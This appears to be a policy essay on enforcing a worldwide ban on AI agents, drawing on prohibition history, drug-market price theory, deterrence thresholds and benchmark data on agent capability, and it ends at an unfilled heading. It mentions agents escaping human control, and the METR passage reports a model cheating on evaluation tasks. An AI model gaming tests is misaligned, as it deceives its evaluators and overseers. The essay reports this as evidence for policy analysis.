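# Enforcing a global ban on a highly profitable technology: what past prohibitions show about banning AI agents

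## What would a ban on AI agents forbid, and what is a prohibition regime?

A ban on AI agents would prohibit building or running general AI agents anywhere in the world but leave simpler AI services legal. An AI service does a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or checking a contract, and then stops. People or fixed procedures decide what comes next. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human direction. A sales manager might ask a service for a list of likely customers, whereas an agent with the goal of raising sales would find the customers, write to them, bargain with them and spend money along the way.

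Supporters of such a ban fear that capable agents could escape human control, and hope that services could provide most of the same benefits without that danger. But the ban would forbid something that many people would pay a great deal to use. Governments have tried such bans before, on alcohol, narcotics, the slave trade, whaling, ozone-destroying chemicals, strong encryption and advanced computer chips. Some of those bans nearly ended the activity, while others left a thriving trade in place. Their history is the closest thing to evidence on whether a ban on agents could hold and what sacrifices it would require.

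### Drexler's services

The idea of advanced AI without general agents owes most to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the way engineers already build AI. Research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a model, choosing its training method, testing it and collecting feedback from users. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, which speeds up progress, perhaps enormously, without any machine that improves itself. Earlier writers on AI risk had usually pictured a single mind-like machine that rewrites itself to become more capable and pursues its own goals in the open world.

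One of those tasks is building new services. When a customer wants something that no existing service does, a development service builds one that can. The stock of services can therefore grow to cover anything people want done, which is why Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". On this account, the services together have general intelligence, though no single system does. His favourite example is a superhuman translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but whose job is still to turn one text into another. Engineers can test such a system before release, use rival systems to criticise its work, and limit the information it receives.

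Drexler also argues on economic grounds that general agents "offer no compelling value". Buyers want a spacecraft designed or a patient cared for, and if AI services can do both, few buyers have reason to pay for a riskier agent that does the same. If he were right, people subject to a ban on agents would lose little by obeying it, and few would be tempted to break it.

Some readers nevertheless conclude that a world of AI services needs a ban on agents, and Drexler's own text contains their premises. Services that can write any AI software could also write a dangerous agent. Drexler expects that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to. His remedy is for people to prepare defences before such agents arrive. They would use highly capable services to rehearse attacks,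 put security systems in place and watch for threatening physical capabilities, so that a hostile agent would meet far stronger opposition. The defenders would need time to prepare, and a ban is one way to provide it, since the same services would also help anyone in a hurry to assemble an agent.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, doubted that services would stay competitive. In *Comments on CAIS* (short for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's term), he argued that many complex tasks cannot be split into separable parts, and that one system using the same abilities across tasks would be more efficient than many specialised ones. He thought firms would also want to remove people from the process, because a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's advice is no longer needed. Yet he warned against relying on global coordination to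 stop agents, "because it's hard and humans are generally bad at it".

How hard a ban would be to enforce depends partly on whether Drexler or Ngo is right about the value of agents. The gain from evasion is how much more a violator earns from the banned good, after the costs of hiding it, than from the best legal substitute. This gain is small if Drexler is right and large if Ngo is right, in which case the ban is harder to enforce for the same reason that people would want one. Commercial experience so far supports Ngo, though not decisively. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, has reported that systems of several cooperating agents are at work in logistics, banking, transport and defence. Their spread shows that buyers value software that carries on without being told each next step. It does not refute Drexler, who always expected agents with stable, bounded jobs and counted them as services.

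No ban on AI agents exists today. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (2025) recounts an appeal at the 2025 United Nations General Assembly for "red lines" on AI development, but these are not yet rules. According to AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, the infrastructure to identify, track and control current agents is still lacking. The remedies it discussed, such as IDs and registration, would make agents traceable but keep them legal.

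### What the law would have to name

States need more than disapproval to enforce a ban. Friedrichs's *International drug prohibition* argues that before they can legitimately repress drug users and traders, a formal regime has to specify which substances and which kinds of behaviour it covers. The Cato Institute's *Just Say Nudge* lists manufacture, sale, transport, purchase and possession as things a ban could cover, along with the profits of trafficking, raw materials and even accessories such as syringes. Modern drug laws tend to cover most of that list. National alcohol Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, banned most of the supply side but did not suppress purchase and possession in the same way.

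A ban on both building and running AI agents would reach further than Prohibition did, because it would also cover users. A person can drink without owning a still, but someone who runs an agent on a rented computer is both its operator and its consumer. Legislators would also have to decide whether to punish people for merely possessing a model that could serve as an agent, and whether to hold the computer's owner responsible.

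Defining what is banned is even harder, because people dispute where a service ends and an agent begins. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Ngo complained that "service" is vague and may stop making sense as AI grows more powerful. One program might write a plan for reaching a goal, and another might carry out the next step of any plan it receives. Each does a bounded task and stops, but a short script that passes work between them produces something that behaves very much like an agent. Drexler's category of services is also broader than the one a ban would probably use, because it includes task-focused agents that choose many of their own actions.

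Whether governments can enforce a ban is a separate question from whether they can agree on what it forbids. To study enforcement on its own, we assume that a workable definition exists and that courts can apply it.

### Nadelmann's theory of prohibition regimes

A prohibition regime is the set of treaties, national criminal laws and shared norms that together forbid an activity across most countries. The standard account is by the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann. *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) examined norms that forbid an activity in both international law and national criminal law, and that apply to governments as well as private persons. Its cases included piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals.

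In his view, two pressures create such regimes. States find that they cannot suppress a cross-border crime alone or in pairs. People are also moved by religious belief, humanitarian feeling, fear, prejudice or the urge to convert others, and these motives don't reduce to political or economic advantage. Power matters a good deal too, since the norms that spread worldwide typically mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated international society. If an agent ban followed that pattern, it would begin as domestic law in the countries that lead in AI, which have the most to give up.

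Nadelmann found that the regimes against piracy, slavery and drug trafficking developed in much the same order:

1. Most societies regard the activity as legitimate, at least for some people under some conditions, and states are often its chief sponsors.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" redefine it as an evil, and open government involvement loses its legitimacy.
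3. Campaigners press all states to make the activity a crime and to conclude international conventions against it.
4. Police pursue it throughout much of the world, and international institutions coordinate their work.
5. In some cases the activity shrinks until it persists "only on a small scale and in obscure locations".

AI agents are in the first of these stages, with early signs of the second. Governments and firms use them openly, while a few campaigners call for limits. The drug regime has been stuck at the stage of worldwide policing for decades. Heroin and cocaine are illegal for non-medical use nearly everywhere, but people still buy them.

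Commitment and money help a prohibition regime move from worldwide policing of an activity to its near-disappearance, but Nadelmann held that the outcome also depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, which he thought new technology could change over time. Hijacking is more vulnerable than drug dealing because it becomes public within minutes and the passengers want the police to come, while a drug sale happens in private between two willing people. An agent at work inside a company looks more like the drug sale, since nobody involved has a reason to complain. However, the computing hardware behind the most capable systems is much harder to hide than a packet of drugs, which makes those systems more vulnerable to enforcement.

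This part of the theory risks being circular, because it is easy to call an activity vulnerable once the police have suppressed it. The theory makes a prediction only if one can identify in advance the features that expose violators, such as bulky equipment, a small number of suppliers or witnesses with a grievance. Nadelmann's other condition is easier to check. States that refuse to conform can badly undermine a regime, so its success depends heavily on whether other states can make them comply.

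### Four ways a ban leaks

A forbidden activity can continue in several ways, including in a state outside the treaty. These ways fall into four kinds, and enforcers need different tools against each.

The most familiar way to evade a ban is through a black market, in which sellers secretly supply willing buyers, as American bootleggers did throughout Prohibition. A black market in agents might consist of hidden operators who rent out access by the hour. Such sellers have to find customers and collect payment, and investigators can look for leads in both activities.

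Covert production needs no customers, because an organisation secretly makes the banned technology for its own use. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to develop them. A trading firm or defence ministry could likewise run agents internally and disclose only the results. Enforcers have no sales to trace, so they must rely on inspections, intelligence or tips from disaffected employees.

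Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of legally avoiding a rule by moving an activity to a place or legal category the rule does not cover. Makers of "designer drugs" alter a banned molecule just enough that the new compound is not on the list of controlled substances, then sell it until legislators ban it too. An AI company could move its servers to a country outside the treaty, or sell the planning program and the step-by-step program described above as two lawful services and leave the customer to connect them. Prosecutors can do little about this because no law is broken, so the remedy is to redraft the law or recruit more signatories.

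The remaining way around a ban is through its exemptions. Prohibition allowed American doctors to prescribe whiskey, and many of their patients mainly wanted the alcohol. An agent ban would probably exempt safety research, and perhaps national defence, and each exemption would attract applicants with other purposes. A legal trade alongside the banned one also makes enforcement harder. Illicit drugs are generally cheaper and easier to find where people can divert them from a legal supply, and an agent ban would leave a very large legal AI industry using much the same chips, models and engineers as the banned one.

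### Three aims a ban may have

How many violations are acceptable under a ban depends on its purpose. The modest aim is to reduce use, as most drug policy tries to do. Caulkins (2025), writing on prohibition for the Manhattan Institute, observes that bans often shrink a market, but that they also use public money, create income for criminals and sometimes make each remaining unit more harmful. A government with this aim weighs the harm avoided against the harm and expense the ban causes, and counts every violation prevented as a gain.

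A government may instead want to prevent a mass market. It can then tolerate a few hidden users, as long as nobody sells the product openly, ordinary firms do not build their business on it, and investors do not fund its improvement. The most demanding aim is to prevent every instance, which makes sense when one violation could cause the full harm the ban is meant to prevent.

The same leak rate can mean success by one of these standards and failure by another. Suppose that 1,000 groups a year try to run a forbidden agent, that all of them would have succeeded without the ban, and that enforcers stop 99 in every 100. The ban has then cut use by 99 per cent, and the ten groups that succeed in hiding are too few to form a mass market, but the ban has not prevented every instance. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that none of *n* attempts succeeds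 is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 1,000, that chance is about one in 23,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of a year without a single success, enforcers would have to hold the leak rate to roughly one attempt in 9,500. Nadelmann treats near-disappearance of the banned activity as the final stage of a prohibition regime, but even that would not meet the standard of preventing every instance.

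The aims also require different kinds of enforcement. Fines and prison terms after the event can reduce use by deterring later violations. Preventing every instance requires interception, or stopping each violation before it takes effect.

Which aim fits AI agents depends on which harms people fear from them. Fraud or lost jobs would grow with the number of agents in use, so a ban that kept the number low would prevent most of the harm. Drexler warned that badly directed, self-modifying agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks, and keeping the number low may not be enough to prevent those. If one in a thousand illegal agents were that dangerous, the ten successes a year in the example would produce a catastrophe about once a century on average. Drexler's defensive services could lengthen that interval by containing some of the agents that enforcers missed, so a higher leak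 rate would be tolerable.

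## How does enforcement change the price of a banned good?

Governments seldom catch everyone who breaks a ban. Enforcement mostly makes the banned good more expensive, because sellers pass their risks and losses on to buyers, and some buyers then go without. The drop in use therefore depends on how much enforcement adds to the price and how strongly buyers react. People who make the good for their own use pay no market price, but they still weigh what they would gain against what they might lose.

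### Risks and prices

The standard theory comes from "Risks and Prices", a 1986 essay on drug enforcement by the American policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. They reasoned that drug dealers charge extra for the risk of prison or of attack by other criminals, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places. Seizures raise dealers' costs more directly. If the police seize a third of all drugs, smugglers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they deliver. Caulkins and Reuter explained in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) that enforcement therefore acts almost like a tax, although the government collects no money from it.

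This "tax" can be far larger than the cost of making the product. Caulkins and Reuter broke down the cost of cocaine sold in the United States in 1990. The wholesale price in Colombia made up about 1 per cent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 per cent, compensation for physical danger 33 per cent, and seizures of drugs and other assets 8 to 11 per cent. The figure for physical danger comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the trade there was near its peak, and may be too high for other times and places. Smuggling added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine, while a courier company would carry a kilogram of something legal from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. Dealers also worked inefficiently to stay hidden, for example by packing drugs by hand because a machine would be too risky to keep.

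Economists disagree about how much the street price of a drug rises when enforcement raises costs early in the supply chain. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border control raises the import price to $75,000. If each dealer passes on only the extra dollars, the street price rises by about 5 per cent. But many of a dealer's costs, such as theft by employees, grow with the value of the drugs, and if all costs grow in proportion to that value, the street price rises by 50 per cent. Caulkins and Reuter thought the actual increase might fall between the two. This matters for any ban that works by restricting an input, since making a cheap ingredient more expensive may barely affect the final price.

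The theory explains why illegal drugs cost so much more than they would in a legal market. It is worse at explaining changes over time, since cocaine became much cheaper in the United States while the number of imprisoned dealers rose sharply. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up further once a ban is in place, though the studies were few and had serious weaknesses. Dealers may misjudge their risks or take years to notice that the risks have changed.

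### The price formula

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned the same reasoning into a formula for the price of a banned good. It needs four quantities, each measured per unit of the good:

- *c* is what the good would cost to supply legally.
- *A* is the avoidance cost, which covers concealment and the expense of working without courts, banks and open markets.
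- *p* is the detection probability. The formula uses the odds of being caught, *v* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.25.
- *F* is the penalty, with prison time converted into the money that a seller would pay to avoid it.

When the police catch a seller, they confiscate the goods and impose the penalty. Competition among sellers pushes the price down until it just covers the expected cost of each unit that reaches a buyer:

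*P* = (*c* + *A*)(1 + *v*) + *vF*

For a good with a legal cost of 100, an avoidance cost of 20, a 20 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 300, the formula gives a price of 120 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 300, or 225. Sellers who send out five units spend 600 making and hiding them. On average the police seize one and impose a penalty of 300, so the sellers must recover 900 from the four units that get through, or 225 each. Of the 125 that the ban adds to the legal price, 20 covers avoidance, 30 replaces seized goods and 75 compensates for the penalty.

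Sellers choose their avoidance costs, since spending more on concealment lowers their chance of being caught. They increase this spending until another dollar would save only a dollar in expected losses. A harsher penalty makes concealment more worthwhile, so sellers respond partly by hiding better.

Tougher penalties also raise profits for the sellers who escape them. In the example, a seller makes 105 on each unit that gets through and loses 420 on each unit that the police seize. Four units get through for every one seized, so the gains and losses cancel out. If the penalty doubled to 600 and nothing else changed, the price would rise to 300 and the profit on a successful unit to 180, though sellers as a group would still only break even.

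### How buyers respond

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. Demand is inelastic when the change is smaller than 1 per cent and elastic when it is larger. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at about −0.5, but warn that reliable data are scarce.

Suppose people would buy 100 units of the good at the legal price of 100, spending 10,000. The ban makes the price 2.25 times as high, so if elasticity is constant, they would then buy 100 × 2.25^e units, where e is the elasticity of demand.

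| | Elasticity of −0.5 | Elasticity of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold at a price of 225 | 67 | 30 |
| Sellers' revenue | 15,000 | 6,667 |
| Change in revenue | up by half | down by a third |

Enforcement can therefore shrink or enlarge the illegal trade, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. When demand is elastic, use and sellers' revenue both fall, but when it is inelastic, use falls by a third while revenue rises by half. Competing sellers only just cover their costs, so the extra revenue goes into concealment, risky labour and compensation for time in prison. Becker and colleagues concluded that when demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement draws resources into the illegal trade even as it reduces consumption.

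Demand is usually more elastic when buyers have a good legal substitute. In *Violence in Illicit Markets*, a study funded through a contractor to the tobacco company Altria, Prieger and Kulick (2014) considered a possible ban on menthol cigarettes. They expected the ban to create less illegal revenue if menthol e-cigarettes stayed legal, because more smokers would switch to them when the price of menthol cigarettes rose. Under an agent ban, AI services would be the legal substitute, so demand for illegal agents would be more elastic if Drexler is right about how well services can replace agents than if Ngo is.

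Some customers will also stop buying because the good is illegal, whatever its price. Prieger and Kulick added these customers to the model, along with others who fear punishment for buying. Both groups reduce demand, which can outweigh the effect of a higher price on revenue. In the example with an elasticity of −0.5, if 40 per cent of buyers gave up the good when it became illegal, revenue would be 9,000, less than before the ban. Large companies with lawyers and auditors may behave like the law-abiding customers, which would make a ban on a business tool easier to enforce than a ban on a drug.

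The effect of enforcement also depends on how many sellers there are. The formula assumes many competing sellers, but Prieger and Kulick also modelled a market in which a few sellers hold back supply to keep the price high. Such sellers already charge so much that demand has become elastic, so enforcement reduces their revenue. Prieger and Kulick doubted that illegal drug or cigarette markets work this way. An illegal market in the most advanced AI might work this way, at least at first, if only a few groups could build it.

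### When a tax works better than a ban

A good's social value is its benefit to buyers minus its harm to everyone else. Becker and colleagues showed that when demand is inelastic, a ban is worth enforcing only if the good's social value is negative, even if policing costs nothing. If the value is positive, reducing the good's use is itself a loss, and because demand is inelastic, sellers also use more resources to supply the smaller quantity.

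Enforcement may not be worthwhile even when a good's social value is negative. At the legal price of 100, the first small reduction in use is worthwhile only if the harm per unit exceeds 100 divided by the size of the elasticity. This threshold is 200 when the elasticity is −0.5 and about 67 when it is −1.5. Becker and colleagues concluded that, with an elasticity of −0.5, the drug war can be justified only if the harm to others is more than twice the value to users.

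Raising the price to 225 is justified only if the good does even more harm. With an elasticity of −0.5, buyers give up 33 units that were worth 5,000 to them, and sellers use an extra 5,000 in resources. To make up for both losses, the ban must prevent 300 in harm for each unit buyers give up, before counting what the government spends on police and prisons.

A tax of 125 per unit would produce the same price and the same fall in use at much lower cost. Buyers would again lose 5,000 in value, but producers would save 3,333 by making fewer units. The government would collect 8,333 in tax, which it could spend on something useful. If a dollar is worth the same to the government as to the taxpayer, society's net loss is 1,667, or 50 for each unit that people no longer use. The tax would be worthwhile if each unit did only 50 in harm, one sixth of the harm needed to justify the ban.

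Becker and colleagues argued that few sellers would go underground to avoid the tax if the government policed untaxed sellers as strictly as it would have policed a ban. An underground seller would still need to charge 225, while a legal seller paying a tax slightly below 125 could charge less. The government would have to keep up the threat of punishment but would seldom have to carry it out.

This argument has two weak points. It assumes that legalising the good would not greatly increase the number of people who want it, and Becker and colleagues admitted that the evidence is unclear. A tax can also be harder to police than a complete ban, because finding a banned good is usually enough to show that somebody broke the law, while investigators of a taxed good must also prove that nobody paid the tax.

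### What changes when the harm could be catastrophic

The case for a tax weakens when a good does more harm than its buyers gain from it at every level of use. Becker and colleagues' model implies that, leaving enforcement costs aside, the best legal quantity of such a good is zero. A tax high enough to achieve that would in effect be a ban. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) describes a limit on quantity as a tax with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate beyond it.

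Kaplow and Shavell nevertheless argued for taxes even when the government doesn't know how much harm an activity will cause. The tax should equal the expected harm, which is the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. Each firm can compare the tax with its own benefit, which it knows better than the government does. If each use of a technology had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the tax would be $1 million per use. Anyone who valued the use at more than $1 million could pay the tax and go ahead, but a ban would stop them too.

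This approach requires an estimate of the probability. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, pointed out that the economist Martin Weitzman's influential 1974 comparison of taxes and quantity limits assumes known probabilities for costs and damages. For a harm that has never happened, experts may disagree by many orders of magnitude. If some put the chance at one in a thousand and others at one in a billion, the right tax in the example lies between $1,000 and $1 billion. A tax below the true expected harm leaves part of the harm unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. The government must also collect the tax in advance, because after a catastrophe the person responsible could not pay for the damage.

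In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) found that the advantage of a strict cap on emissions over a tax could be small. He simulated a world economy in which damage from warming rises steeply beyond 3°C, and compared the best possible tax with the best possible cap. The cap never improved expected welfare by more than 10 per cent over the tax, although that could still mean hundreds of billions of dollars. Both policies were far better than doing nothing. A cap controls emissions exactly, but it cannot guarantee that warming stays below 3°C, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause.

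Pizer's result applies only partly to a technology that could cause a catastrophe in a single use. Climate damage comes from the combined emissions of many people, so it makes little difference which emitters pay the tax and continue. If a single use could do the full damage, each user who pays and continues could cause the catastrophe, and those willing to pay the most may be running the most powerful systems. A tax therefore suits harms that build up with the number of users, but it is a poor way to prevent every use.

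A possible catastrophe also changes whom the police should pursue. Becker and colleagues recommended concentrating on small and financially weak sellers, because driving them out raises the price without wasting effort on efficient producers who would stay in business anyway. That makes sense for a government that wants to reduce total use, but one trying to prevent a catastrophe would have to pursue the most capable producers first, even if this barely affected the price.

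If a good could cause a catastrophe, its social value may be negative enough to justify a ban even when demand is inelastic. But inelastic demand will make the ban expensive, and the government will have no tax revenue from the good to pay for enforcement.

### The deterrence threshold

For a company that secretly uses a banned technology in its own business, the question is whether the threat of punishment outweighs the benefit. Let *g* be the gain from evasion if nobody catches the violator, and *F* the loss if the authorities do. With detection probability *p*, the violator's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*. This is negative, and the violation a bad bet, when

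*p* > *g*/(*g* + *F*)

The required detection probability climbs quickly if the gain grows while the penalty stays the same:

| Gain if uncaught | Loss if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | 9% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $90 million | $10 million | 90% |
| $990 million | $10 million | 99% |

If legislators could always set the penalty at ten times the gain, a detection probability just above 9 per cent would be enough in every row. But a fine cannot take more than the violator owns, and lawyers call people who are too poor to pay "judgment proof". A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that in fines, whether it hopes to make $1 million or $990 million. The state can also imprison its owners, but lifespans and legal maximum sentences limit that penalty too. An established company with billions in assets is easier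 to deter than a start-up with the same opportunity, because it has much more to lose.

The formula also assumes that a caught violator forfeits the gain. Sometimes the authorities cannot take it away, for example because the violator has already spent the money or used the banned technology to make a discovery. The violator then keeps *g* whether or not they are caught, so the detection probability must exceed *g*/*F* to deter them. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection will not deter them.

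In a black market, the gain adjusts to the risk. The seller in the earlier example made 105 on a successful unit and lost 420 on a seized one, so the threshold was 105/525, or 20 per cent. This equalled the chance of detection because competition had moved the price to the point where the risk was just worth taking. If the police catch more sellers, the price rises until the risk is worth taking again, and the trade disappears only when buyers refuse to pay that price.

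A seller's chance of being caught depends on how many people break the law. If a market grows tenfold and the police force only fivefold, each seller's risk falls by half. Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping". Caulkins and Reuter inferred that a banned market can settle at either of two sizes. It can stay small, with a few sellers who each face a high risk and struggle to find customers, or become large, with so many sellers that each is fairly safe. In most models, a market keeps growing by itself once it reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its full size. Caulkins and Reuter therefore thought that police were better at preventing a mass market than at breaking one up, but conceded that prevention is hard to prove because nobody can observe the market that would otherwise have formed.

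### Violators who do not calculate this way

Research on crime suggests that a severe penalty is a poor way to make up for a low detection probability, although it works in the threshold formula. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews five studies of the threat of prison that he found convincing. Three found no deterrent effect from harsher punishment. One of these examined longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, and the other two examined the move from juvenile to adult courts. In one of the court studies, young men who reached adulthood knew that their risk of jail had risen but reported no clear change in behaviour. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, reduced arrests by about 20 per cent among people with two strikes, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

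In the fifth study, courts experimented with ways to make people pay overdue fines. The threat of imminent jail worked well even when the term was short. Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and added that deterrent effects are usually weak.

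These findings make the threshold harder to meet. If the gain equals the penalty, the probability of detection must exceed 50 per cent. Doubling the sentence lowers this threshold to 33 per cent in the formula. But if offenders hardly distinguish between ten years in prison and twenty, the real threshold stays close to 50 per cent, and only better detection will help deter them.

Most of this evidence concerns street crime, and executives may respond differently. Nagin noted that people who are arrested can lose their standing with family, friends and employers, whatever sentence follows. A well-paid engineer or company director has a lot of standing to lose, so a moderate chance of exposure might deter them more than it deters a drug dealer.

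The formula fits governments and ideologues less well. A state that breaks a treaty may face sanctions, lost trade or military retaliation, depending on whether other states are willing to impose them. Its motive may be security rather than profit. If it believes a rival is secretly building a banned weapon, it may see obeying the ban as the greater risk. People who break the law for a cause may accept prison or even welcome the publicity of a trial. Raising the penalty does little to stop them, so enforcers have to rely on interception.

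## How much would people gain by using banned AI agents?

The gain from breaking the ban depends on how much better agents are than the best services the ban allows, so it can be far smaller than the whole value of AI. Suppose agents would save a firm $5 million a year and the allowed services would save it $3 million. Breaking the ban would then be worth $2 million a year, before subtracting the cost of hiding the violation. If the allowed services improved enough to save the firm $4.5 million, the gain would fall to $500,000, even though the agents were as useful as before.

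Published estimates of AI's value rarely isolate this difference. Most combine agents with services, or compare agents with having no AI at all. They are still useful if we know whether each is likely to be too high or too low.

### Tools and agents

The best-known argument for a large difference is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology and statistics. The essay compares agents with "tools", which supply information and leave people to act on it, much as AI services do. Branwen relies partly on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process brings smaller and smaller benefits, because the slowest remaining part takes up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed.

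Suppose a job has 90 minutes of work that AI can speed up, plus 10 minutes for a person to check and approve the result. A firm using AI agents skips the human check and approval, while a firm using AI services keeps them.

| Speed of the AI compared with a person | Time with approval | Time without approval | Advantage of dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.2 times as fast |
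| 10 times | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 12 times as fast |

Better AI can therefore widen the gap between agents and services, even when both run on the same model. But extra speed is worth a lot only in some businesses. A trading firm can lose money in a fraction of a second, while a client waiting for a contract may not mind another ten minutes. Firms could also legally replace some human approvals with fixed procedures, such as a rule that accepts any invoice below $500.

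People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players added a great deal by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human errors, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. In a business, the person working with the AI often knows things the AI may not, such as what the customer wants or what the company promised last year.

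Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also always decline to act and just answer a question, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, though this does not show how much better it would be. Several of Branwen's examples would be legal under an agent ban, such as a neural network that concentrates on the most relevant part of a picture, because it makes that choice within a single bounded task.

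Drexler, who doubted that agents would offer buyers much that services could not, also pointed to shared learning. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers experience a thousand times as fast as it would from one car, and each car bears a thousandth of the development cost. A company hiding an agent could not share experience so freely, which would give legal services an advantage.

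But a self-driving car is an agent, of the steady, bounded kind that Drexler counted as a service. If a ban also covered such agents, people could gain a lot by evading it, even if he was right that self-modifying agents with open-ended goals add little value.

Companies are building agents because customers want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow this down, but thought that "the pressure will always be there". The strength of that pressure depends on how much agents earn and save.

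### What customers pay

The simplest measure is vendors' revenue. Customers presumably think an agent product is worth at least its price, so revenue gives a minimum for its total value to them. But revenue is a poor guide to what they would lose without the product, because they may have good substitutes. Blake (2026) reported in *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* that Microsoft had expected to spend more than $1 billion a year on Anthropic's Claude for its own staff. It then cut that spending by over a third and moved employees to GitHub Copilot, its subsidiary's coding assistant. Because Copilot was a good substitute, Microsoft presumably lost much less than the $300 million or more it stopped paying. Copilot also includes agents, so the switch does not show how well Microsoft would have done with services alone.

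Revenue figures have another weakness as evidence about a ban, because many subscriptions cover both a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that works alone. The price does not show which of them the customer values.

### What the same work would cost in wages

Another method is to find out which tasks agents can complete and add up what an employer would pay people to do them. The most widely known measurements of which tasks agents can complete come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent would succeed half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than the expert. To estimate the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity,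 then fits a curve that relates their times to the agent's success rate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year.

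The exact numbers are uncertain. Before METR added longer tasks, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

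Even a perfect measurement would not give the gain from evasion, which also depends on the cost of doing the task legally and on how often the agent fails. Suppose a 40-hour task costs $4,000 in wages at $100 an hour, but a person using legal AI services can do it for $3,200. A banned agent costs $600 to run and check, and half the time it fails and the person has to do the task after all. The average cost with the agent is $600 plus half of $3,200, or $2,200. The firm gains $1,000 over the legal option, a quarter of the $4,000 in wages.

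A firm could gain more by learning which tasks to give the agent. METR found that among tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. A firm that gave its agent only tasks it reliably completes would save $2,600 on each 40-hour task in the example.

METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and they require no knowledge of the company or its customers. Agents do worse on messier work. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

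GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of paid work. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and other work typical of 44 occupations, and experts compare the results with professionals' work without knowing which is which. Each task is a single request with a single result, so an AI service could still do it legally under a ban on agents. High scores on GDPval therefore suggest that much of AI's value would survive the ban.

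The Remote Labor Index, launched the same year by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses whole freelance projects, so it comes closer to the work of agents. At launch, the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to an acceptable standard. Models have become much stronger since then but still struggle with some ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An agent below this standard could still save money if an employee can quickly correct its work.

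### Experiments on productivity

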